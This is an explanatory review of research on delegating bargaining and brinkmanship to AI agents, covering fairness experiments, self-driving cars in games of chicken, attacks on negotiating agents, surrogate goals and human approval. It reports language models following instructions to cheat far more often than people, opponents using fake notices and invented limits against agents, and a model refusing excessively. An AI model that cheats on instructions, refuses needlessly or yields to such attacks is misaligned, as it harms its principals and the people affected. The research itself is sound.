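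People who program agents may accept fewer unfair offers mainly because they decide in advance, rather than because a machine acts for them. In another experiment, de Melo and colleagues asked some people to decide beforehand which offers they would accept, without mentioning an agent. These people accepted 46% of unfair offers, compared with 45% for people who programmed agents and 60% for those who responded in the moment. De Melo and colleagues think that planning for every possible offer makes people rely more on general ideas of fairness.

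This would be useful in brinkmanship, since a principal who writes a delegate's instructions before the crisis may tell it to refuse an ultimatum that the principal would accept just before the deadline. But the effect may not carry over to Chicken. De Melo and colleagues mention an experiment in which Brandts and Charness had people play Chicken both in the moment and by choosing in advance, and found no difference.

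People also offered less to other people's agents than to humans, an average of 6.3 tickets compared with 7.3, so sending an agent may invite lower offers. However, they were no more likely to accept a bad offer from an agent than from a person. These agents only carried out decisions people had already made, and nobody had said the decisions were irreversible. Automation may therefore pressure an opponent only when it comes with a believable claim that no one can intervene.

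In a later study by the same team, 1,225 volunteers programmed self-driving cars in a game that set their own interests against the group's. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that participants programmed the cars to cooperate more than they did when making the decisions themselves. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, this held even when people could reprogram their cars during the game. They also adjusted the programs in response to others' behaviour. Principals who react this way are open to opponent shaping, even if their delegates don't learn.

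*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment closer to the original dare, in which 150 pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely. Automatic braking made people more likely to give way. This is the reverse of what one might expect from Powell's analysis of missile defence, in which a party with some protection from disaster pushes harder.

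### Avoiding disaster at one's own expense

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied delegation under a shared risk of disaster. Players in groups of six started with 40 units of money each. Each player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units a round into a common fund, and the group had ten rounds to reach a total of 120. If they reached the target, everyone kept what they had left. If they fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose it all. As in Chicken, each player would rather let others make the sacrifice, but everyone suffers if nobody does.

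Groups of people playing without agents reached the target in 8 of 12 games. Groups whose members chose a ready-made agent succeeded in 13 of 15, and groups whose members customised one succeeded in 7 of 8. These samples are small, and if the seven failures had fallen at random among the 35 groups, the human groups would have had four or more about 16% of the time. Mixed groups of three people and three agents succeeded in 11 of 16 games, about the same rate as people alone.

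The customised agents could be easy to exploit. About 41% of them followed what the researchers call compensatory rules, paying more when the rest of the group paid less. Such a rule helps to prevent disaster, but it also rewards anyone who refuses to pay. If one player paid nothing and five compensating agents covered the whole 120 units, that player would keep 40 units and the others an average of 16. Only about 10% of the agents paid more when others paid more. Payoffs also varied more between players who used agents than between those who played themselves, as one would expect if some agents were paying for others.

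A principal in a strike or supply dispute could make the same mistake by telling its delegate to avoid a breakdown if the other side won't. That instruction may well lower the risk of disaster, but it also gives any opponent who learns of it a reason to stand firm.

### Fairer or more dishonest?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that participants were less honest when they delegated a task to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest. The share fell to about 75% among those who gave a machine an exact rule for each number, and to about half among those who chose examples for it to learn from. When they set the machine's dial between "maximize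 accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

The vaguer instructions let people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. A principal in brinkmanship could similarly tell a delegate to get the best deal and let it decide whether to bluff or how much risk to run. The principal might have refused a 10% risk of bankruptcy if the delegate had asked.

Language models also followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues gave participants' written instructions to human agents and to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Human agents followed about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned money for obeying. The models followed about 95% in the die game and about 60% in a tax-evasion game where the tax went to the Red Cross. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating, especially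 when the researchers added them to the end of the participants' instructions.

Obedience makes a tough instruction more credible, because the opponent has less reason to hope the delegate will refuse. But the principal also loses a subordinate who might refuse a reckless order. Misreporting a die roll is very different from carrying out a ruinous threat, however, and all four models are now old, so newer ones may refuse more often or object to different things.

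These results conflict less with the experiments on fairness than they seem to. De Melo and colleagues asked people to specify a decision for each offer or example, whereas people using the dial could choose a goal and ignore how the machine would reach it. That difference is only part of the explanation, because people who wrote exact rules for the die game were still less honest than people who reported for themselves. The starting points also differed. In the die game, 95% of people were already honest when they reported for themselves, so delegation could hardly have increased honesty, while offers of 6.4 tickets out of 20 left plenty of room for more generosity.

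Honesty is also different from fairness. A principal might tell its delegate to lie about its limits to get an even split. In the die game, no other player was present to be treated unfairly. In the shared-risk game, paying into the fund was partly self-interested, because failure would probably have left each player with nothing. Neither experiment tested what people would order a delegate to do when they could win by threatening someone else with disaster.

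Earlier research is divided too. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite experiments in which people who delegated to other humans chose agents who would act selfishly on their behalf, and negotiation studies in which people programmed selfish agents. De Melo and colleagues cite work by Grosz and others in which people demanded more through an agent than in person. A general rule that delegation makes people kinder or crueller therefore probably won't predict a delegate's behaviour, which depends too much on the game and the form of the instructions.

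### Reluctance to give up control

A credible commitment requires the principal to give up control, which people generally dislike. In the two experiments by Köbis and colleagues that used written instructions, 74% of participants said, after both delegating the task and doing it themselves, that they would rather do it themselves next time. Most of those who delegated in the shared-risk game also said they would prefer to play themselves, even though groups that used agents succeeded more often. Letting people customise the agent made them somewhat more willing to delegate again.

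*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same AI system, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 243 participants played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used, in groups of three. The AI suggested moves as an adviser, commented on moves the player had planned as a coach, and made the moves itself as a delegate. Players could not change or veto the delegate's moves.

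Players preferred the adviser but gained most with the delegate. In the earlier study, groups without AI had captured about 54% of the possible gains. Access to a delegate raised that share by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the adviser. Only the delegate's effect was distinguishable from chance, and correcting for multiple comparisons made even that doubtful.

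About half of the delegate's benefit went to players who weren't using it, because they received better offers. That is good in a trading game, where a well-chosen deal benefits everyone, but it would worry a principal in a contest over a fixed prize, where a better offer to the other side reduces the principal's share.

People may delegate more readily when nobody can tell. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated about 41% of their decisions on average to a language model when the other side could not see the delegation. Overall payoffs hardly changed. In brinkmanship, though, secret delegation would put no pressure on the opponent.

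Players in *Choose Your Agent* could also decide at every turn whether to use the delegate or act for themselves. This option is a sensible safeguard in a trading game, but it would undo the commitment to a delegate in Chicken.

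## Evidence from systems in use: self-driving cars and commercial agents

A passenger in a driverless taxi delegates a series of small games of Chicken to it. When the taxi and a pedestrian reach the same piece of road at the same time, one has to wait, and the passenger and the pedestrian would each prefer that the other did. Each encounter involves only a few seconds and a small chance of injury, but encounters are so frequent that people can learn how the taxi behaves.

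### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that the caution of self-driving cars would favour pedestrians. On most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they would suffer far more in a collision and can't rule out a drunk or inattentive driver. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so pedestrians can step out whenever they like as long as it has enough room to brake. Millard-Ball expected this to slow self-driving cars in city centres, and thought the cars might also cut in on each other, since the other car would always brake.

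*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) illustrates the pedestrian's choice between walking and waiting with made-up payoffs. Walking is worth 1 if the car yields, waiting is worth −1, and the paper's result implies that a crash is worth about −1,000. Walking is then better only if the car yields more than 99.8% of the time, so the pedestrian's critical risk is 0.2%.

According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball's argument also requires the pedestrian to know what kind of car is coming. If 90% of cars are driverless and always stop, while human drivers fail to stop one time in 20, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart faces a 0.5% risk that the next car won't stop. That is above the limit, so the pedestrian should wait for every car. A robotaxi with conspicuous roof sensors loses this protection because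 pedestrians can see that it is driverless.

### Sequential chicken

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled such an encounter as a series of games, now called sequential chicken. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, use these rules:

1. The car and the pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross, each along a line of squares.
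2. On every turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They can't swerve, stop completely or communicate except through their speed.
3. If only one slows, the tie is broken. The other passes first, and the one who slowed loses time.
4. If both make the same choice, they are still level but closer, and they play again.
5. If both are at the crossing point or the square next to it at the same time, each pays a penalty for contact, measured in seconds.

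We can solve the game by working backwards from the last turn on which the players can avoid contact, when both are three squares away. They make contact immediately if both go fast and a turn later if both go slow. Suppose a turn lasts one second, so going slow loses half a second, and contact counts as a loss of 100 seconds, the value Soni and Fox used for their vehicle. If the other player slows with probability *q*, the average loss is 100(1 − *q*) seconds from going fast and 0.5 + 100*q* seconds from slowing. These are equal when *q* is 99.5/200, or just under 50%, so the players make contact about half the time.

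Players who start further apart have more chances to break the tie. Working backwards with the same numbers gives a probability of contact of about 20% from five squares away and 2% from ten. It never reaches zero in this equilibrium. If the pedestrian knew the car would never risk contact, the pedestrian would go fast every time and the car would always lose time. In a crowd, the next pedestrian could do the same, and the car might never get through.

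However, the car loses more by making this threat than by yielding. From ten squares away, each side loses an average of 2.6 seconds in equilibrium play, counting the risk of contact, while a car that gives way to a pedestrian who never slows loses only one second. By this calculation, risking contact makes sense for the car only if yielding would lead to a much larger loss, for example because one pedestrian's success encourages many others to do the same.

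The same calculation works for any penalty larger than the time lost by slowing, not just a collision. Soni and Fox suggest that the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close may be enough. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, propose sounding a horn or spraying water. Fox and colleagues limit their result to encounters in which position is the only signal of intent, so better signals might reduce the risk.

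Soni and Fox tested the model with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people walked in front of it 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the pedestrians had to take unusually small steps. They became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts, but the contact penalty that best fitted their behaviour was only 3 seconds. Pedestrians won 57% of the contests. This is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting point to keep the contests close. The experiment also didn't test a vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much time the threat saved.

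A person riding in the vehicle could stop it at any moment and had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved all said that they had been testing this person on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. The vehicle's software allowed some risk of contact, but these pedestrians knew that the person on board would step in to prevent it.

### What happens on real roads

Camara and colleagues describe trials in which a driverless minibus ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it, sometimes just for fun. Millard-Ball predicted this behavior, though Camara and colleagues give no counts.

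The best measurements are of drivers changing lanes in front of Waymo robotaxis. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's own recordings to compare 706 of these lane changes with 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
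| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in left Waymos about two metres less room than they left human-driven cars, but the most dangerous cut-ins were less common in front of Waymos. The cars that cut in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 4 km/h for those cutting in front of a human-driven car. A faster car pulls away after it merges, so it can safely use a shorter gap.

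Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe intent. Some drivers may be taking advantage of the Waymo, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably. Waymos also leave more space in front of them than other cars do, which may invite cut-ins that would not otherwise happen. The recordings come from a dataset that Waymo researchers described in 2021, so they show how people drove around the company's earlier cars.

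Experiments suggest that how people drive around an automated car depends on what they know about it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) compares studies of how much room people require before pulling out or overtaking. In two studies that told participants how automated cars behave, people accepted shorter gaps in front of those cars. Three studies that did not tell participants this found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment. The studies reviewed in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) generally found that people drove closer to automated cars, but in one of them only drivers who were already aggressive or moderate became more aggressive. So opponents may not exploit a cautious delegate much until they find out that it is cautious.

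News reports describe more hostile behaviour. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a crowd in San Francisco cheering at two in the morning as men climbed on a Waymo. At one point, three of the cars had stalled. Such incidents show that people can immobilise the cars, but not how often they do, and climbing on a car is closer to vandalism than to bargaining over who goes first.

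### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Bindley told NPR that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo used to let the other go every time (*Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025). A Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was no longer in front of it.

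Waymo gave other reasons for making its cars more assertive, so the change doesn't prove that people were exploiting them or that Waymo solved the problem. Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. A passive car can get stuck behind a parked delivery truck without anyone taking advantage of it. Another Waymo manager, David Margines, argued in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what other drivers expect. None of these reports measures whether people cut in or step out in front of the cars less often than before.

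The older cars did not always yield, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a test in which the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in a week failing to stop for him at a marked crossing. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars assess whether a person is about to cross and may keep going if the cars beside them do. This was one man's test on one street, but it shows that stepping out in front of a Waymo carried some risk.

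Assertive driving does not seem to have made the cars more dangerous than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. These figures leave out near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If the cars now win more contests by frightening people, the harm might show up in near misses and not in the crash statistics.

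### Deterring abuse without adding danger

Critics of the game-theoretic argument reply that the law can punish people who abuse cautious cars, so the cars don't need to threaten anyone. With the payoffs of Şahin and colleagues, stepping out in front of a car that always stops is 2 points better than waiting. A fine removes this advantage if its size times the chance of being caught exceeds 2. The fine therefore has to be more than 2,000 points, twice the loss from a crash, if police catch one offender in 1,000, but only more than 4 points if the car's cameras identify half of them.

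Cameras may do little to deter people from bullying self-driving cars unless a penalty follows. Gizmodo reports that Eric Meyhofer, then head of Uber's self-driving programme, said people bullied its test cars despite being on video. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that no Western city would accept automatic fines based on facial recognition, and notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have all relaxed their jaywalking laws since 2020. It argues that social norms are more promising, perhaps helped by a loud alarm or a remote operator scolding offenders through a loudspeaker. Its main evidence is that other norms have changed, such as those about smoking in restaurants.

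Şahin and colleagues tested how rules and norms affect jaywalking in a virtual-reality game in which 36 people delivered pizzas and could save time by jaywalking. Participants jaywalked more in front of automated cars than human-driven ones, largely because the risk was lower. Traffic rules and enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both. This gives some support to the argument that laws can deter people from exploiting automated cars, although the sample was small and nobody faced real cars or fines.

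Fines were less effective in a laboratory game with 326 participants, reported in *Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars* (Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez, 2019). Players chose to drive fast, drive slowly or let the car drive itself. Driving faster earned more but made accidents more likely for everyone. A fixed fine had no effect. When other players could pay to increase the fine, fewer people drove fast, even though the chance of being fined was the same. But average speed did not fall, because safer roads led some people to drive themselves instead of using the automatic car. The experiment was about speeding, so it is only indirect evidence about people who block or cut in on driverless cars.

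An automated car can also punish people itself. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online driving experiment in which some people took the automated car's right of way. When the car adapted its driving to punish them, they took its right of way again significantly less often. Like the fines, this result suggests that a delegate can discourage exploitation by making it unprofitable afterwards, without threatening a disaster during the contest. Such punishment works only if the same people meet the car again or hear about its policy.

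### Commercial buying and negotiating agents

The law gives much less protection in commerce. Blocking a taxi may be an offence, but a supplier who tells a purchasing agent that an offer expires at noon is usually just bargaining. Bluffing is also safer, because a supplier who threatens to walk away can usually come back later with a better price, while a pedestrian who misjudges a car may be injured. In laboratory tests, opponents have used invented limits and urgency to win very lopsided deals from language models, and a supplier could try the same tactics with little risk.

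Evidence from self-driving cars can't show how often suppliers succeed in exploiting purchasing agents. These agents' negotiations are normally private, and the companies that own the records have little reason to reveal which tactics work. Even with the records, it would be hard to tell whether an agent that paid more after an ultimatum had given in to a bluff or the supplier really had another buyer. A researcher would need to know what suppliers did when the agent refused. If most came back with a lower price, the agent had probably been conceding to bluffs. A company could find this out by having its agent refuse a small random share of ultimatums on unimportant contracts.

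## Protections for a delegated negotiator, and tests of them

A company that finds its purchasing agent conceding to bluffs can tell it to refuse more often. But some of the threats it then refuses will be real, and the other side will harm the company by carrying them out. A surrogate goal can reduce that harm without changing how often the agent refuses.

### Giving the opponent something harmless to threaten

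Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. The principal gives its delegate an extra goal of preventing something that would cost an opponent money but not harm the principal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way.

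To put made-up numbers on this, suppose Alice gains $400 if Bob leaves, the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost business, and his agent gives in to 40% of threats. If Alice always carries out the threats that Bob's agent refuses, either kind earns her an average of

0.4 × 400 − 0.6 × 100 = $100.

Bob's agent still gives up the market 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, Bob loses $1,000 if Alice runs the advertisements and nothing if she burns her money, so the surrogate goal saves him $600 per threat on average. Alice gains as much as before, so the agent is no less exploitable. If the agent always gave in, the surrogate goal would not help Bob, because Alice would never have to carry out a threat.

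The agent has to treat the two threats alike. If it gave in to only 30% of threats to burn money, perhaps because it realised that burning does Bob no harm, Alice would earn $50 on average from them, so she would go back to threatening advertisements. Even if the agent treats both threats alike, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, suggests in its 2026 research agenda that the harmless threat could be slightly cheaper to carry out. For example, if the agent treated $95 burned like $100 of advertising, Alice would gain $3 on average by switching. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that the agent could instead give in less often to ordinary threats, but this would also change how it treats opponents who never notice the surrogate goal.

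### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. Each scenario has three versions: an ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers ran each version 20 times and compared how often the models gave in.

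In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones, possibly because people who make strange threats in training texts usually have some reason to expect them to work. The researchers added instructions to correct both habits before they tested surrogate goals. Without such instructions, an opponent might succeed with a threat that would hurt no one.

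The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals. In another, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples so that it would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. A third method used three separate conversations with a model. In the first, the model checked for a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrote that threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it decided whether to give in after seeing only the rewritten version, which contained no sign that the original threat was harmless. In a fourth method, the researchers also trained the model that did the rewriting.

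They then tested for side effects with 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. A delegate with a surrogate goal should treat these as it did before it was given the goal.

| Method | How well responses to harmless threats matched responses to ordinary ones | Change in behaviour when nobody was making a threat |
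|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering at once | Much worse than the methods below | Over 10 points |
| Prompt, reasoning first | Much worse than the methods below | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5 points at most |

The last column gives rough percentage points, which the researchers estimated from averages of squared differences. These figures favour the three-step method, which performs almost as well as fine-tuning and leaves other behaviour nearly unchanged. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores did not fall. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

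The researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before they published, and all these models are now several generations old. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better. The test also had no live opponent, which is a bigger gap. A real opponent would have to learn of the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future studies could measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

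Alice could cheat by "burning" money into an account she secretly controls. Her threat would then cost her nothing to carry out, and she would earn an average of $160 instead of $100, so the surrogate goal would have made Bob's agent easier to exploit. Surrogate goals also protect only against harm that an opponent chooses to inflict, but much of the danger in brinkmanship comes from accidents, which nobody can redirect towards a harmless target.

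### Replacing the disaster

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies. The parties could also bargain as before but agree in advance on a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails. For example, two states might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares such arrangements to single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

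Suppose two players in Chicken, with disaster at −200, each stand firm 20% of the time and average 40 points. If they agree to replace the disaster with an outcome worth 0 to each, the same as yielding to an opponent who stands firm, their average rises to 48. But standing firm is then safe, and if both players respond by always standing firm, each gets 0. The agreement is an improvement only if neither side makes tougher demands because of it.

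*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this problem for agents that bargain through programs able to read each other. Each program makes the demands it would have made anyway. If the demands clash and both programs have a similar rule for this case, they propose alternatives that both sides prefer to conflict, and carry one out if their proposals match. Suppose one AI demands half of a contested resource, while another demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if refused. With such a rule, they would still fail to agree on a split, but they could fight without the device.

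The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each agent has its own reason to adopt a program of this kind, and that neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. Unlike delegates that insist on an even split, the agents don't have to agree beforehand on what would be fair. An agent can discourage greed by offering the alternative only to an opponent that hasn't raised its demands to take advantage of the offer.

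The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, which builds on DiGiovanni's work, lists three assumptions that need more study. One is the proof's assumption that the agents commit independently, since a real agent might announce its commitment first to influence the other. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but it has not yet checked the details.

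The proof also assumes that an agent doesn't expect opponents who reject the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. Such opponents might bargain harder if they set their demands by a crude test, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. One of the paper's algorithms also offers its fallback unconditionally, which opponents could exploit, so the Center wants to rework that algorithm.

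The third assumption is that each agent can verify what the other would have demanded under different circumstances. This is the hardest assumption to meet with today's language models, because they are difficult to inspect. A surrogate goal might avoid the problem if a principal adopted it before making any other bargaining decisions and then delegated fully. The opponent would then only have to verify that the delegate had the new goal. The Center treats this as an open question, and reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

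### Selling the risk to an outsider

Players can also avoid the disaster while keeping the loss that makes them cautious. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a method in which players commit to act on the result of a symbolic version of the game, then play it, for example by writing their moves on paper. The symbolic game must have the same strategic structure as the real one, so that the players can expect to make the same choices in it. If every outcome is at least as good for both players as the corresponding real outcome, and some are better, both should accept the arrangement even if they disagree about who would have won.

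Payments between the players are not enough to achieve this in ordinary Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, every outcome except the crash is worth 100 points in total, so one player can gain among these outcomes only if the other loses. A change that keeps the strategic structure must rescale all of a player's payoffs by the same formula. If that formula leaves 0, 50 and 100 unchanged, it also leaves −200 unchanged.

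Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside buyer. With these payoffs, the players sell the buyer a contract that pays 500 points if both write "stand firm" and nothing otherwise. If both do write it, they take the even split of 50 each instead of crashing, then pay the buyer 250 each. This leaves each player with −200, the same as in a crash. A buyer who expects this to happen in 4% of games would pay up to 20 points for the contract. Splitting those 20 points raises each player's average from 40 to 50, as much as they would get if both always yielded. Neither has a reason to make tougher demands, because each still loses 200 points if both write "stand firm".

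The scheme works only for losses that the players can pay in money, so it might suit a strike but not a nuclear war. The buyer must also have no influence over the game. If the opponent secretly owned the contract, it would gain 500 − 200 = 300 points when both stood firm, three times what it would gain by winning, so it would do better if the delegate refused to yield.

If one player's victory is worth more than the other's, payments between the players can sometimes help without a buyer. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, one player's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −6, while the other player's payoffs stay the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player, and found that adding payments to symbolic games produced more frequent and larger improvements than earlier methods. But payments made it harder to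 agree on which improvement to adopt, since they give the players more ways to shift gains between them.

None of these arrangements corrects a delegate's tendency to give in too easily. Surrogate goals and renegotiation leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this an advantage because it makes the other side more willing to accept such arrangements, but it also means that a principal with a weak negotiator remains at a disadvantage.

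### Floors and caps on risk

A principal can limit its own delegate without the other side having to accept or verify anything. The most familiar limit is a reservation value, the worst terms that the delegate may accept. In the splitting game that Wang and colleagues used to attack six models, a strict floor of 30 points, the principal's true minimum, would have prevented every losing deal. But the opponent could still have exploited the delegate by offering exactly 30 and keeping all the profit. A floor of 50 would have secured half the profit, but would also have ruled out deals with honest counterparts who couldn't offer that much.

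A program outside the language model should read the contract directly and enforce the floor. A delegate that checked the floor only in its own reasoning could accept a false notice like those the opponents sent in Wang and colleagues' study. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a similar design for military agents. Separate monitors each check one aspect of a rule, and a program combines their results into a single decision that people can audit.

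In brinkmanship, a strict floor can cause the disaster. Suppose the delegate may accept no less than 40 points and the opponent has committed itself to giving no more than 30. The delegate must keep refusing until the disaster happens, although its principal would much rather have 30 points than the disaster's −200.

A cap on total risk prevents this by setting the point at which the delegate must give way, as long as the principal has said that the cap overrides the floor. If the worst concession is worth 0, a 10% cap limits the average loss to 20 points per contest, whatever the opponent does. But the cap can also make the delegate easier to exploit. To deter an opponent from committing to take all 100 points, the delegate must refuse more than one time in six, which is more often than a 10% cap allows. If the delegate refuses as often as the cap allows, the opponent averages 0.9 × 100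 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 points by committing, compared with 50 from an even split. With these payoffs, a principal who wants to deter such opponents needs a cap of at least 17%.

An opponent can also exploit the cap by exaggerating the danger. If each round carries a 2% risk, a 10% cap allows five rounds. If the opponent persuades the delegate that the risk is 5%, the delegate will concede after two. The delegate should therefore base its estimate of the risk on the principal's own information. A principal who has no such information may be better off limiting the number of rounds, though an opponent could undermine that limit by speeding up the crisis.

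### What to keep secret

Keeping the floor and the cap secret makes the delegate less exploitable if the opponent can't discover them in other ways. But models are poor at keeping secrets, as Shah and colleagues' house sales showed. Keeping the exact numbers in the outside program is safer, because the delegate then learns only whether an offer is acceptable. An opponent who rents the same model to rehearse won't get that program.

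The opponent can still learn about the floor by watching which offers the delegate refuses. The principal can make refusals less informative by having the delegate reject some acceptable offers too, but this causes delay and loses a few deals. In a brinkmanship contest, each refusal also increases the danger, so this protection has a greater downside when the stakes are high.

A policy of refusing ultimatums can deter opponents only if they know about it, so the principal should publish the policy but keep secret the worst terms it would accept. These aims conflict when an opponent asks for proof of the policy, because inspecting the delegate's instructions could also reveal those terms.

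### Authority to walk away

In a sale, an agent allowed to end the talks can ensure that the principal does no worse than it would by going elsewhere. This permission can also make the agent harder to exploit, because an opponent that pushes too hard risks losing its own profit. In brinkmanship, there is often no safe alternative to a deal. When a factory is running out of parts, leaving the talks has the same effect as refusing to concede, so an agent allowed to leave is also allowed to let the factory stop.

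The principal can change this before the talks begin by improving its alternative. If a second supplier or a larger stock of parts reduces the harm of a breakdown from 200 points to 50, the principal's critical risk rises from 33% to 67%. The delegate can then hold out for longer without pretending that a breakdown would be less harmful than it is. This is one of the few protections that reduce both exploitability and the loss, and it doesn't depend on the AI.

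An opponent may also want the delegate to walk away. A supplier looking for an excuse to leave an unprofitable contract could provoke the delegate into ending the talks and then blame the buyer. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, insults made talks between copies of GPT-4 break down more often. Requiring the delegate to make a final written offer before it leaves would make this tactic harder, since the record would show what the supplier had turned down.

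### Human approval before irreversible steps

Designers can program the software around a model to hold certain actions until a person approves them. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval for every recommendation that could affect weapons or operations. The agent must also give a justification that a commander can trace back to its data. These requirements would let a person catch an obvious error, such as a delegate's belief in a fake notice about the rules.

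Requiring a person's approval mainly caps the loss. It can make exploitation easier, because an opponent who knows that a person can overrule the delegate will bargain with that person instead. It also weakens any commitment to stand firm, which is why the board in Schelling's house sale had to be out of reach.

It is hard to decide which steps need a person's approval, because in brinkmanship doing nothing can be irreversible too. If a person must approve every concession, the delegate stands firm while it waits. At a 5% risk of disaster per hour, waiting four hours for a manager to wake up adds a 19% chance of disaster. If a person must instead approve every further hour of standing firm, the delegate concedes while it waits, and an opponent can win by issuing a short ultimatum while the manager is asleep. For a principal who considers disaster much worse than conceding, the second rule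 is safer, although the opponent will benefit from it.

An opponent can also send so many proposals that the person approving them stops reading carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that interactions between agents can overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene. Requiring approval only for large decisions would help, but an opponent might then split a large concession into small ones, unless the approval threshold applies to their total.

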